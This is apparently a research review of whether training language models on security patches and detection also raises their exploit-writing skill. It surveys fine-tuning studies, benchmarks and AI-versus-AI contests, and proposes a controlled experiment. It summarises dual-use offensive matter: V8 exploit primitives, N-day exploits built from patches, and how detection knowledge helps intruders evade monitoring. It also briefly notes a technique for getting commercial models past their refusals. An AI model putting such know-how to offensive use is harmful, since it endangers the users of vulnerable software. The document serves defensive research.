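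Anthropic has also renamed its OSS-Fuzz test the Binary Exploitation Benchmark, and thezvi reports a jump in success on it. If the share of targets with any success also rose, the earlier scores of about 80% were not at the ceiling, and Opus 5 may have been as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. If the jump came only from higher grades, the earlier discovery scores may still have been at the ceiling.

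## Open-weight models trained on known security data

Anthropic publishes many scores for its models but little about their training data. Researchers who work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually describe their training data and often test the same model before and after training. Their models are weaker than Anthropic's, but their experiments test transfer more directly. Most of them have a stronger "teacher" model work through tasks with tools, then fine-tune a student model on the transcripts that end in a verified success.

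### Training on proofs of concept

The largest of these efforts is *Feyospace-v1*, which a seven-person independent team published in September 2026. The team fine-tuned three of Alibaba's Qwen models on 164,269 transcripts, about 28,000 from ordinary coding and the rest from security and hardware tasks. The team drew the security tasks from about 70,000 reproductions of publicly recorded vulnerabilities, 9,312 capture-the-flag challenges, nearly 13,000 flaws in the history of the Linux kernel, and 1,601 cases that require a working exploit.

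| Starting model | Proofs of concept, before and after | Rise in log-odds | Contests, before and after | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.8% → 51.3% | 2.28 | 33.2% → 46.2% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% → 63.2% | 0.36 | 45.5% → 52.2% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.1% → 50.1% | 0.89 | 28.3% → 40.1% | 0.53 |

The proof-of-concept scores come from CyberGym, and the contest scores combine Cybench with two other sets of challenges. Every model improved on both, with larger gains on proofs of concept. But the training data covered both kinds of task, so neither gain counts as transfer.

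The lower a model's CyberGym score was at the start, the more it gained. The team examined 200 tasks in detail for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that gained the most. Before training, the model submitted more than one candidate input on 24.5% of the tasks, often using the checker's replies to guide its search. After training, it submitted more than one on 3.5%, because it analysed the flaw differently and worked out a better input before submitting anything.

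The team says its security environments include checks for repairs as well as exploits, but it reports no patching scores. It also didn't train a control model on the coding transcripts alone, so the effect of the security data is unknown. The training made the models more likely to comply with harmful cyber requests in five of six comparisons with their starting models. If the starting models refused any of the test tasks, part of the apparent gain in skill comes from the trained models being more willing to attempt them.

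Even the training data is less certain than the detailed counts suggest. The body of *Feyospace-v1* describes a technique for getting commercial models past their refusals as one of the project's methods, but its ethics statement says the team excluded the technique from the final pipeline.

*CyberFactory*, published in August 2026, included a purely defensive task. It fine-tuned a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters on proofs of concept, patches and answers to security questions, and named the result OpenAegis. While collecting transcripts, the researchers gave the teacher model a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities: inspect the source, explore candidate inputs, check the evidence and revise. OpenAegis did not have the procedure during testing but had learned to follow it. Across its test runs, it compiled programs with a memory-error detector 1,795 times, compared with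 155 for the starting model.

OpenAegis reproduced 58.1% of the CyberGym vulnerabilities, up from 29.6% for the starting model with the same tools and one-hour limit, a rise of 1.2 in log-odds. The researchers published no scores for patching or for answering security questions, and they leave an equally rigorous evaluation of both to future work. They describe the model as defensive, but the only gain they measured is in reproducing vulnerabilities, a skill that attackers also use.

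The researchers also didn't train a version without the patches, so it's unclear how much practice at patching contributed to the CyberGym gain. Some of the gain may not come from security knowledge. After training, the model put about twice as many operations into each command it ran, which it could have learned from transcripts of any long programming task.

### Training on exploits and contest problems

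OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so the company wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make this one. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unreleased version called cybermax, which OpenAI trained on high-school and college capture-the-flag challenges and on other challenges that were not in its tests.

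Cybermax scored three percentage points below o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time, on professional-level challenges. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks that required linking several steps into a complete attack. No model solved any of them, even with hints, so the results cannot show whether training on contests made a model somewhat better at real operations. OpenAI concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI's cyber tests did not include patching, which was reasonable for a study of misuse but leaves the effect on defence unknown.

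The three main models in *Feyospace-v1* failed to reach the two highest of ExploitBench's five tiers, which require primitives that work outside the V8 sandbox and full control of the program. The paper then used only the exploit part of its data to fine-tune Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the 125-billion-parameter model that could reproduce flaws but get no further. The model's coverage of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities rose from 12.96% to 19.05%.

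On two V8 flaws, the trained model achieved eight of the 16 capabilities. It gained exploit primitives tied to the V8 engine: finding where an object sits in memory, making the engine accept a fake object, and reading and writing memory inside the sandbox. It gained no primitives outside the sandbox and did not achieve full control on either flaw. If coverage is an average over all the flaws, it rose from about two capabilities per flaw to three, still below the 3.66 that Claude Opus 4.7 achieved.

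This result shows that exploit data can move a model past the point where it had stalled. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because the training tasks were close to the test. They included V8 flaws, and some of their checks covered the same primitives as the test, such as finding an object's address. The team also reports no CyberGym score for this model, so it is unclear whether training on exploits also made it better at writing proofs of concept.

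The way the team obtained some of its exploit transcripts may be more informative about the skill. The teacher model could not reliably exploit a private set of 55 V8 flaws, so human experts supplied only the missing idea whenever it got stuck, an average of 3.6 times per flaw. The team rewrote each hint as if the teacher had thought of it, and with the best accepted method the teacher completed 32 exploits. In one case, the teacher had crashed a test build of V8 but could not repeat the crash under normal settings until an expert explained that the flaw survived only the first time the engine optimised the function. General debugging skill had not been enough to discover this, which fits the view that the last stages of an exploit depend partly on specialised knowledge.

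The team says early runs with a model of about 300 billion parameters have produced complete exploits in several cases, but calls these results preliminary.

Exploit training does not always carry over, even to other kinds of exploits. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write exploits from vulnerability records. The model's score on flaws that let an attacker run code rose from 6.58 to 9.38, with particularly large gains in how safely and repeatably the exploits could be run. Training brought no improvement on path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder.

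The small model had probably learned something narrow, so this result doesn't show that exploiting the two kinds of flaw takes unrelated abilities. If a small model learned to patch without getting better at exploits, the explanation could be the same, so that result alone would be weak evidence that defence and offence are separable.

### Attack and defence models from the same vulnerabilities

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra, Dholariya, Shangari and Khatri, May 2026) comes closest to training separately for attack and defence. It presents two models under the SuperIntel name, one for each, and concludes that security needs specialised models like these. All five authors give addresses at super-intel.ai, so they have an interest in the result.

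The paper illustrates the training data with a path traversal flaw in Gradio, a toolkit for building web interfaces. The attack example shows how to recognise the application, confirm that it serves files, and try several ways around its checks. The defence example explains the cause, corrects the code, and gives a search for finding such attempts in server logs. The search has to cover the disguised forms of the attack, so the defence data includes much of the same information as the attack data.

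Both models started from the same model and learned from paired data, so they could have provided a good test of whether attack and defence skills can be trained separately. That test would have required scoring the starting model and both trained models on an attack task and a defence task. The paper doesn't report the starting model's scores or either trained model's score on the other's task.

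The defence model correctly classified 87.3% of 150 functions as vulnerable or harmless. OpenAI's Codex 5.3, the best general model in the test, classified 83.3% correctly, which is six fewer functions. The defence model also raised false alarms on 7 of 72 harmless functions, compared with 11 for Codex. But its developers trained it to answer "harmless" when unsure, which reduces false alarms without adding any skill. It missed more vulnerabilities than four of the six general models did.

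Recognising vulnerable functions is a skill that attackers use too. The defence model was also trained on patches and detection rules, but the paper does not evaluate the ones it writes. The paper uses the attack model inside a larger system for testing web applications and reports that the system found about as many flaws with other models in the same role.

The paper calls optimising one model for both purposes "structurally impossible", on the grounds that a model trained to avoid false alarms will refuse to write attacks. But caution in judging code is different from refusal to attack it, and a model could learn to be careful about calling a function vulnerable while still being able and willing to exploit one that clearly is. The paper does not test its claim, and even if the claim were true, it would concern the models' behaviour rather than their capability.

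### Ordinary software repair and hacking

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) concludes that debugging skills do not transfer to security, which is evidence against the idea that fixing code and breaking into it rest on the same ability. It tested SWE-agent-LM, two models that others had trained on software engineering tasks, on three sets of capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The larger model solved 12.7% on average, compared with 23.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. The smaller one solved none. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) also states that training centred on code does not transfer effectively to security.

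The comparison is imperfect because SWE-agent-LM was trained from a coding variant of Qwen2.5, while *Cyber-Zero* compares it with the general model, and the coding variant's own contest scores are missing. The researchers also read the smaller model's attempts and found that it failed to follow basic instructions, and a model that can't operate the testing software will score zero regardless of what it knows about security.

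A later step in the same study helps distinguish between these explanations. The researchers fine-tuned all the models on 9,464 contest transcripts. To produce them, they had one copy of a language model attempt each challenge while another copy imitated the computer's replies.

| Model | Before contest training | After contest training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10.8% | 16.8% |
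| SWE-agent-LM, 7 billion | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32 billion | 12.7% | 26.3% |

The models trained on software repair ended up scoring almost the same as the general models. They should have finished ahead if repair practice had built attack skill that they could not at first display, or behind if it had destroyed such skill. Repair practice probably made little lasting difference to attack skill, and the low starting scores probably reflected trouble with the task format. But these models were weak by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might learn more general lessons from the same practice.

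*Feyospace-v1* compares two other models, Nex-N2-mini and Ornith, both built from the same starting model with coding-oriented training. The starting model solved 19.7% of the university-level challenges in NYU CTF Bench, while Nex-N2-mini solved 4.8% and Ornith solved 23.4%. Ornith's gain is about seven challenges out of roughly 190, which could be chance, but Nex-N2-mini's drop is too large to be chance.

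Conversely, training on security work seems to help with ordinary tasks. *CVE-Factory* fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5 working on more than 1,000 reproduced vulnerabilities. On Terminal Bench, a test of general command-line work, the fine-tuned model's gains included four more security tasks, three more debugging tasks and two more tasks that involved training models. Security training may transfer to general programming more readily than the reverse, but this is uncertain because the studies used different models and tests.

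### What each study trained and what it measured

The table shows the training and results for the models discussed so far, except *CVE-Factory*'s. An arrow separates scores from before and after training, and "empty" means the study gives no score for that skill.

| Model and training data | Analysis or proofs of concept | Hacking contests | Exploits or network attacks | Security patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
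| Three Feyospace models: coding and mixed security tasks | 9.8% → 51.3%; 54.5% → 63.2%; 29.1% → 50.1% | 33.2% → 46.2%; 45.5% → 52.2%; 28.3% → 40.1% | No primitives outside the sandbox after training | Empty |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: exploits only | Empty | Empty | 13.0% → 19.1% of capabilities | Empty |
| OpenAegis: proofs of concept, patches, questions | 29.6% → 58.1% | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| SuperIntel defence model: causes, patches, detection | 87.3% after training | Empty | Empty | Empty |
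| SuperIntel attack model: attack transcripts | Empty | Empty | No score of its own | Empty |
| Cybermax: contest challenges | Empty | 3 points below o3 after training | 0% after training | Empty |
| Qwen3-32B in *Cyber-Zero*: contest transcripts | Empty | 22.0% → 33.4% | Empty | Empty |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32 billion: software repair | Empty | 12.7% after training | Empty | Empty |
| Nex-N2-mini and Ornith: mainly coding | Empty | 19.7% → 4.8%; 19.7% → 23.4% | Empty | Empty |
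| Qwen3-8B: exploits written from vulnerability records | Empty | Empty | 6.58 → 9.38 on code execution; no gain on path traversal | Empty |

The last column is entirely empty, although two of the models had patches in their training data. Researchers have mostly measured what is easiest to check automatically and what has a public leaderboard. This favours crashes and contests over patches, which are harder to grade. As a result, these studies show that developers can raise skills that attackers use, often at low cost and in small teams, but not how much defensive skill the same training adds or whether developers could add it alone.

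### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a model on patches alone and compared its exploit writing with a control's. *CVE-Factory* comes closest. Its training tasks centre on vulnerable code and how to fix it, and it includes a comparison model trained on 4,000 transcripts of general command-line tasks. But Terminal Bench's security tasks do not measure exploit writing, so solving four more of them could reflect better attack skill, better defence or better use of the command line.

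Some evidence suggests that training models on patches could help attackers. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether models can turn patches to compiled programs into exploits, and in 17 of 26 successful attempts the model drew directly on differences introduced by the patch. This result doesn't show whether studying thousands of patches makes a model better at exploiting other flaws, but an experiment could test that.

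The experiment would start with one open-weight model and train three copies of it:

- The patch copy learns from transcripts of security repairs, each verified with a known proof of concept and the program's ordinary tests.
- The control copy learns from repairs of ordinary bugs.
- The exploit copy learns from exploits for the same vulnerabilities that the patch copy repaired.

All three sets of transcripts should come from the same teacher and match in number, length, programming language and, where possible, project. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) also varied only one thing in its training data. It fine-tuned each of five small models twice, once on vulnerable code paired with its patched version and once on unpaired code, although it studied detecting vulnerabilities rather than exploiting them.

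The exploit copy serves as a check that the test can detect gains in exploit skill. If training directly on exploits does not raise the exploit score, a flat score for the patch copy is not evidence that patch training leaves exploit skill unchanged. Testing the exploit copy on patches would also show whether exploit training improves patching. Some of the test flaws should be of a kind missing from the exploit copy's training data, since the results for path traversal suggest that exploit practice may not carry over even to other exploits. The patch copy's gains on exploits could then be compared fairly with the exploit copy's.

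Another version of the patch copy could leave out every transcript in which the teacher built its own attack to test a repair. If exploit skill rose only with those transcripts, the developer could drop them and keep most of the defensive training, but would lose some quality in checking patches.

The tests could use *PatchBench* (2026) to measure patching. *PatchBench* moves old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same programs and changes the surrounding code so that the original fix no longer works and a model can't succeed by remembering it. CyberGym would measure proofs of concept, and ExploitGym and ExploitBench would measure exploits. The training data should exclude the projects in all of these tests, and the researchers would have to account for refusals.

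Since the copies start from the same model, their scores before training cancel out, and the effect of the patch data on any task is simply the patch copy's log-odds minus the control's. If *p*ₛ is the success rate of the patch copy and *p*꜀ that of the control on *n* independent problems, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(1 / (*n* *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ)) + 1 / (*n* *p*꜀(1 − *p*꜀)))

On ExploitGym's original 898 problems, the margin would be 0.2 if both copies succeeded about 30% of the time, which is small enough to rule out all but a minor effect. If both succeeded only 5% of the time, the margin would be 0.42, and the test could miss a 50% increase in the odds of a working exploit. An open-weight model would probably start with a low success rate, since Mythos Preview solved only 17% of these problems in two hours. Running each copy several times on every problem and comparing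 the copies problem by problem would reduce the margin, and ExploitBench's partial grades would show progress short of a full exploit.

The researchers should also train each copy more than once. The gap between Nex-N2-mini and Ornith suggests that training details can change a score by more than the effect under study.

| Result, compared with the control | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The patch copy improves at patching but not at exploits, and the exploit copy does improve at exploits | Patching is separable from exploitation, at least for this model and in this direction |
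| The patch copy improves at patching and proofs of concept but not at exploits | Defensive training adds to shared skills but stops short of exploit writing |
| The patch copy improves about as much at exploits as at patching | The two tasks rest largely on one skill |
| The patch copy and the control improve equally at exploits | General practice at repairing code raises exploit skill, and the security data adds nothing |
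| The patch copy does not improve at patching, or the exploit copy does not improve at exploits | Neither side, because the training or the test has failed |

Before training, the researchers should decide how large a rise in exploits the results must rule out for a flat score to count as separating defensive from offensive skill. Success with one model would not settle the question for stronger models, which may learn more general lessons from the same patches. Anthropic and other large developers are better placed to run the experiment on stronger models, because their models already write enough exploits to make a change easy to detect.

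## Patching and attack detection compared with exploiting

No published study has shown whether training a model to patch vulnerabilities also makes it better at exploiting them. Less direct evidence comes from comparing what defensive and offensive tasks require and how the same models score on each. These comparisons can't prove that training improves one skill without the other, but they can show where that is most plausible.

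### What a correct patch requires

A correct patch removes the cause of a flaw without breaking the program's intended behaviour. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that fell short. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen folder, and a hostile archive could make it write files elsewhere. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's path began with the path of the chosen folder. This stopped the reported attack, but the check compared characters rather than folders. If the chosen folder was called "target", files bound for a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed. The maintainers did not close that gap until 2025.

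The developers who wrote the first fix understood the weakness and put the check in the right place, but they misjudged the full range of inputs it had to reject. An exploit writer can ignore that range because one working input is enough. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) describes a file server with the same kind of flaw in several places. An attacker needs only one of these flaws, while a defender must find and fix them all without switching off downloads, which are the server's purpose.

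An exploit writer can also usually ignore the project's conventions and the needs of its other users. But some exploits do require knowing the program's intended behaviour. To exploit a missing permission check, for example, an attacker has to work out what the program is supposed to forbid. Patching and exploitation also both require understanding the cause of the flaw, so training that improves this part of patching could improve exploitation too.

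### Why "the crash is gone" is too weak a test

A working exploit demonstrates that it works, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out, but a patch has to be checked separately. The usual check is to rerun the known proof of concept and then run the developers' tests. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass both and still leave the underlying defect reachable by another route, for example if it only guards the place where the program crashed.

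A patch can also block an attack by breaking the program's normal functions. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. It replayed the historical attack against each patched contract, then replayed ordinary transactions that should still work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases but kept the ordinary transactions working in only 1.1%. Checking only whether the attack was blocked would have made the model look almost perfect at patching.

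Ordinary tests miss errors as well. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches for general software bugs, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark's tests. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches failed. Another check flagged 260 patches because they behaved differently from the human-written fix. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Intended behaviour can be unclear even with both patches to compare.

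Security patches were unreliable even before language models wrote them. *SoK* (2025), a review of automated repair, cites an estimate that 7% of security patches do not fully remove the flaw and another 5% introduce a new one.

A stricter test is to attack the patched program. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system in which one agent (a model with tools) writes a patch and another tries to defeat it. The next patch must then block each attack that succeeded. In 41% of runs across 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a new attack that worked after a patch had stopped the original one.

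This process improved the final patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested them against attacks that neither agent had seen, and compared them with patches that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, wrote in a single pass. Of the attacks that the official fix stops, the final patches blocked 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for the single-pass patches. Of the attacks that still work after the official fix, the final patches blocked 62.5%, compared with 42.1%.

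Attack skill is therefore useful for patching, and removing all of it from a model would probably make its patches worse. But the attacking agent only had to show that the flaw was still there, for example by writing a file outside the permitted folder. For a memory flaw, that means writing a proof of concept, which takes much less skill than taking control of a hardened program. The attacks also came from a separate agent, so a separate model could supply them, and the patching model might then need little attack skill of its own.

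CWE-bench is designed to apply the stricter standard. Its 250 tasks cover 185 types of weakness, and models have to find the flaws before repairing them. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing in 67.1% of attempts, and three other models scored within three points of it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed in 57.6%, and each attempt cost about four cents. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not test exploitation, so these scores don't show how the models' patching skill compares with their exploiting skill.

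### BountyBench

If patching and exploiting are largely one skill, models that are good at one should be good at the other. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of both on the same software. It has 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real systems, and each vulnerability had earned someone a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw. Agents had to detect and demonstrate an unnamed flaw, exploit a flaw they had been told about, or patch one. A patch passed if the supplied exploit stopped working and the system's tests still succeeded.

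The models are old by now, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts per task:

| Model and software | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| o3, Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o4-mini, Codex CLI | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, custom agent | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
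| GPT-4.1, custom agent | 0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, custom agent | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| o3, custom agent | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, custom agent | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

The three agents that used commercial coding software were much better at patching than at exploiting, but this lead came from the software around the models. Two of the models were also tested in the custom agent. Moving o3 from that agent to OpenAI's Codex CLI raised its patching by 2.8 log-odds and its exploitation by only 0.4. Moving Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Code raised patching by 1.5 and lowered exploitation by 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the software's tools for reading and editing files help with patches more than with exploits. Refusals may also have contributed, since the two Codex agents refused in 11% to 14% of cases.

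The software also affects how closely the agents' ranking on exploiting matches their ranking on patching. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, is only about 0.1 across all eight agents. It is about 0.7 among the five that used the same custom software, though five agents are too few to establish much.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could pass their checks and still leave the flaw partly open or break something untested. The 90% scores are therefore upper limits on how often these agents produced good repairs.

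### Contests between AI agents

In attack-and-defence contests, each team has to break into its opponent's machine while repairing its own and keeping its services running. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 23 such contests between AI teams. Of the 46 teams, 54.3% patched a vulnerability and 28.3% gained initial access to the other side's machine. Defence no longer had this lead when success also required a team to keep its services available and prevent attacks completely.

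*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes 20-minute matches in which each team had one attacking and one defending agent per machine. Between 40% and 50% of the matches ended in ties, which the paper interprets as evidence that the competing models were about equally capable. Ties can also mean that neither side achieved much. In the 23 earlier contests, the most common result was that both teams kept their services running and neither captured anything.

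These contests also measure speed and how well agents divide their time, so they are a poor way to compare a model's two skills.

### Whether newer rankings match

CyberChainBench scored ten agents in 2026, each a combination of a model and software. An exploit's score is the agent's profit as a share of the original attacker's. A patch passes only if it stops the attack and ordinary transactions still work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best exploit score, 43.7%, and patched 23.4% of its cases.

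The exploit and patching rankings mostly agree, with one large exception. GPT-5.2 scored only 17.5% on exploits, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.4, but patched about as well. Huang and colleagues give two patching figures for GPT-5.2, 24.5% and 17.5%, compared with 19.1% for GPT-5.4. The rank correlation across all ten models is about 0.6 with the first GPT-5.2 figure and 0.9 with the second.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave three systems the same 209 memory flaws to attack and repair:

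| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 161 | 175 |

Opus 4.7 came second at attack and last at repair. On flaws where a program uses memory it has already released, it succeeded at all 20 attacks but only 11 repairs. The two OpenAI models are easier to compare because they used the same software. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.0 log-odds in attack but only 0.1 in repair.

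CyberChainBench and this test both include a pair of OpenAI models that differ greatly in attack and hardly at all in repair. This counts against the idea that the two skills always rise together, although here attack rose much more than repair, the opposite of what a defender would want. It is weaker evidence about training, because the models differ in many undisclosed ways. The test of the 209 flaws was also lenient. A repair passed if the program still compiled and the signs of the attack disappeared, even if the patch broke the program's normal functions. The attacks only had to reproduce those signs, which is closer to writing a proof of concept than an exploit.

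Heldt and colleagues used a stricter standard for repairs in five other pieces of software, whose flaws had no public solution. Seven systems attempted both attack and repair, and the rank correlation between their scores on the two tasks was close to zero. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max averaged 0.533 out of 1 for attack and 0 for repair, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.044 for attack and 0.217 for repair.

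Rankings on two patching tests can disagree just as much, so the disagreement doesn't show that the skills are unrelated. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had the best repair score of those seven systems and the worst score of the eleven models on CWE-bench. With so few pieces of software, a model's rank may depend mostly on which flaws the researchers happened to choose.

Studies also disagree about which task is hardest. In their end-to-end benchmark, Shi and colleagues found that agents often succeeded at patching but struggled to find flaws and write proofs of concept. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes a similar conclusion from an earlier smart-contract test, which found that discovery was the main bottleneck. On CyberChainBench, by contrast, patching was the hardest task for nearly every model. Which task is hardest depends largely on how much the agent is told about the flaw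 and how strict the patch checks are. A high patching score alongside a low exploit score is therefore weak evidence of defensive specialisation unless the two tests are about equally demanding.

Heldt and colleagues also let agents attack each other's repairs. After an original exploit had stopped working, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals. In a related experiment, the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, but the attacker also won whenever the repair failed to compile or broke the program. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail, so they can't say how often an attacker defeated a sound first repair.

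### What a published patch gives an attacker

A patch can help an attacker even if the model that wrote it has no offensive skill, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) deliberately gives models the patch, and treats reaching the repaired lines as mostly a matter of reading it. The eight publicly available models it tested could reach those lines for nearly every flaw, and they routinely caused crashes. The patch did not supply the later steps of an exploit, and only GPT-5.5 took control of the program's execution, on a single flaw.

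In June 2026, Anthropic measured how far its own models could get towards an exploit when given a patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For Firefox, the models received the changed source code with the maintainers' regression tests removed, since such tests can amount to a proof of concept, as in the bzread case. For Windows, they received only compiled programs, the differences between versions and Microsoft's short public advisories. Anthropic's safeguards were off.

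| Model | Firefox: proofs of concept | Firefox: exploits | Windows: proofs of concept | Windows: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 | 18 of 21 | 8 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows proofs of concept cost roughly $2,200 in total, and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The longest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Mozilla released the Firefox fixes a median of 19 days after making them public in its source code, so an attacker with such a model would often have had an exploit before users could install the update.

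The two models differed much less at proofs of concept than at exploits, as on the other exploit tests. Xiao and colleagues did not report results without the patches, so it is unclear how much Mythos Preview's success depended on them.

These results concern the information in a patch, not the skill of writing one. Even if a developer trained a model that wrote excellent patches and could not exploit anything, attackers could still use its patches to find the vulnerabilities and use another model to write the exploits. Training can't solve that problem, but installing updates faster would reduce it.

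Working backwards from a patch to the flaw takes skill, because it requires understanding why the change was necessary. A model trained on thousands of flaws and their repairs would probably get better at this. Patch training could then help attackers find N-days without teaching the model anything about later stages such as escaping a sandbox. A test of patch training should therefore include some tasks where the model receives the patch and some where it doesn't.

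### Writing detection rules and reading logs

Detecting attacks has less in common with exploiting vulnerabilities than patching does. A person who watches a network for intruders mostly reads logs, the records that computers keep of what happens on them, and may never look at the code of a vulnerable program. The work requires knowing what traces attacks leave and what normal activity looks like.

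Microsoft's *CTI-REALM*, the one defensive test in Epoch AI's cyber index, measures part of this work. To build it, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) began with 37 public reports and references on attacks and how to detect them. They used these to carry out attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems, and collected the logs, which also contain harmless activity. In each of 50 tasks, a model must find the relevant report, explore the logs and write a rule that detects the attack. An easy task might involve a single suspicious command, while a hard one requires connecting events from several sources.

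The finished rule accounts for 65% of the score and loses points for both missed attacks and false alarms. The rest of the score is for intermediate steps, such as choosing the right logs. Of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 0.637 out of 1, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.624 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.587. OpenAI's best result was 0.572, and its small o4-mini model came last with 0.360.

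The Claude scores on CTI-REALM are close enough that the differences could be due to chance, whereas Opus 4.5 was well ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench. Skill at hacking contests seems to have risen faster than skill at detection, though CTI-REALM may also be less sensitive to differences in skill, because it has only 50 tasks and gives partial credit for routine steps.

In each of three generations, GPT-5 models scored slightly higher at the medium reasoning setting than at the high one, though by less than the margin of error. Very little reasoning did hurt GPT-5.1, whose score dropped from 0.513 at the medium setting to 0.373 at the low one. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a similar result from CyberSOCEval, a test of malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, in which reasoning models gained less than they do in coding and mathematics. If detection depends less on the abilities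 that make models better programmers, it may be easier to train separately from exploitation.

Other tests cover related tasks. In ExCyTIn-Bench, for example, agents investigate threats using logs from Microsoft's security software. Incident response also requires deciding which machines to disconnect, what evidence to keep and when it is safe to restore a service. None of these three benchmarks covers those decisions, which depend on the organisation and its business and have little to do with writing an exploit.

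Detection is probably the defensive skill that training is most likely to improve without also improving exploit skill. Chakraborty and colleagues designed their intermediate scores to also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a developer could test this fairly easily by training a model on their tasks and comparing its ExploitGym or ExploitBench scores with a control's. No published study appears to have done so.

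### Whether detection skill helps attackers hide

A model could become more useful to attackers without scoring higher on exploit tests, because attackers also need to avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues list avoiding detection as a separate step of a real attack, alongside finding targets and delivering the exploit. A model that can judge whether a series of actions would trigger a detection rule could help a defender improve the rule, or help an intruder choose actions that the rule misses. The same knowledge serves both sides more directly here than in patching, where an attacker still has to build an exploit.

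This overlap has limits. Many detection rules are public, so attackers can already study them without a model. An intruder usually doesn't know which rules a particular organisation uses or what its normal activity looks like, and general skill at detection can't supply that information. Some signs of an attack are also hard to avoid. Someone who steals a large database has to move the data, even if they know the defenders are watching for unusual transfers.

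Tests of exploit writing would not reveal an improvement in evasion, nor would simulated network attacks with no penalty for setting off alarms. A better test would have the detection-trained model and its control attack the same monitored network, and record how far each got before the defenders noticed. CyScenarioBench comes closer to this than most benchmarks because it includes responsive monitoring. If detection training improved evasion but not exploitation, it would still favour defenders in some settings, since evasion is of little use to a model that can't break in. The improvement would be more worrying if attackers could pair the model with another that writes the exploits.

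## Cyber models that differ in what they are allowed to do

A developer can also leave a model's skills alone and control who may use them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reserved their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a review of that model by the consultancy Futurum Group.

Two versions of a model can differ in skill, in their willingness to help, or only in their filter, the separate software that checks requests and replies. A "cyber" version may have had months of extra training, or it may be the ordinary model with fewer checks. Only a difference in skill could show that training separates defensive skill from offensive skill.

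### Anthropic's filters

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 has stricter safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, which goes to approved users. Both have the same underlying skill, but filters alone can sharply lower a model's test score, as they did for Opus 4.7 on CyberGym.

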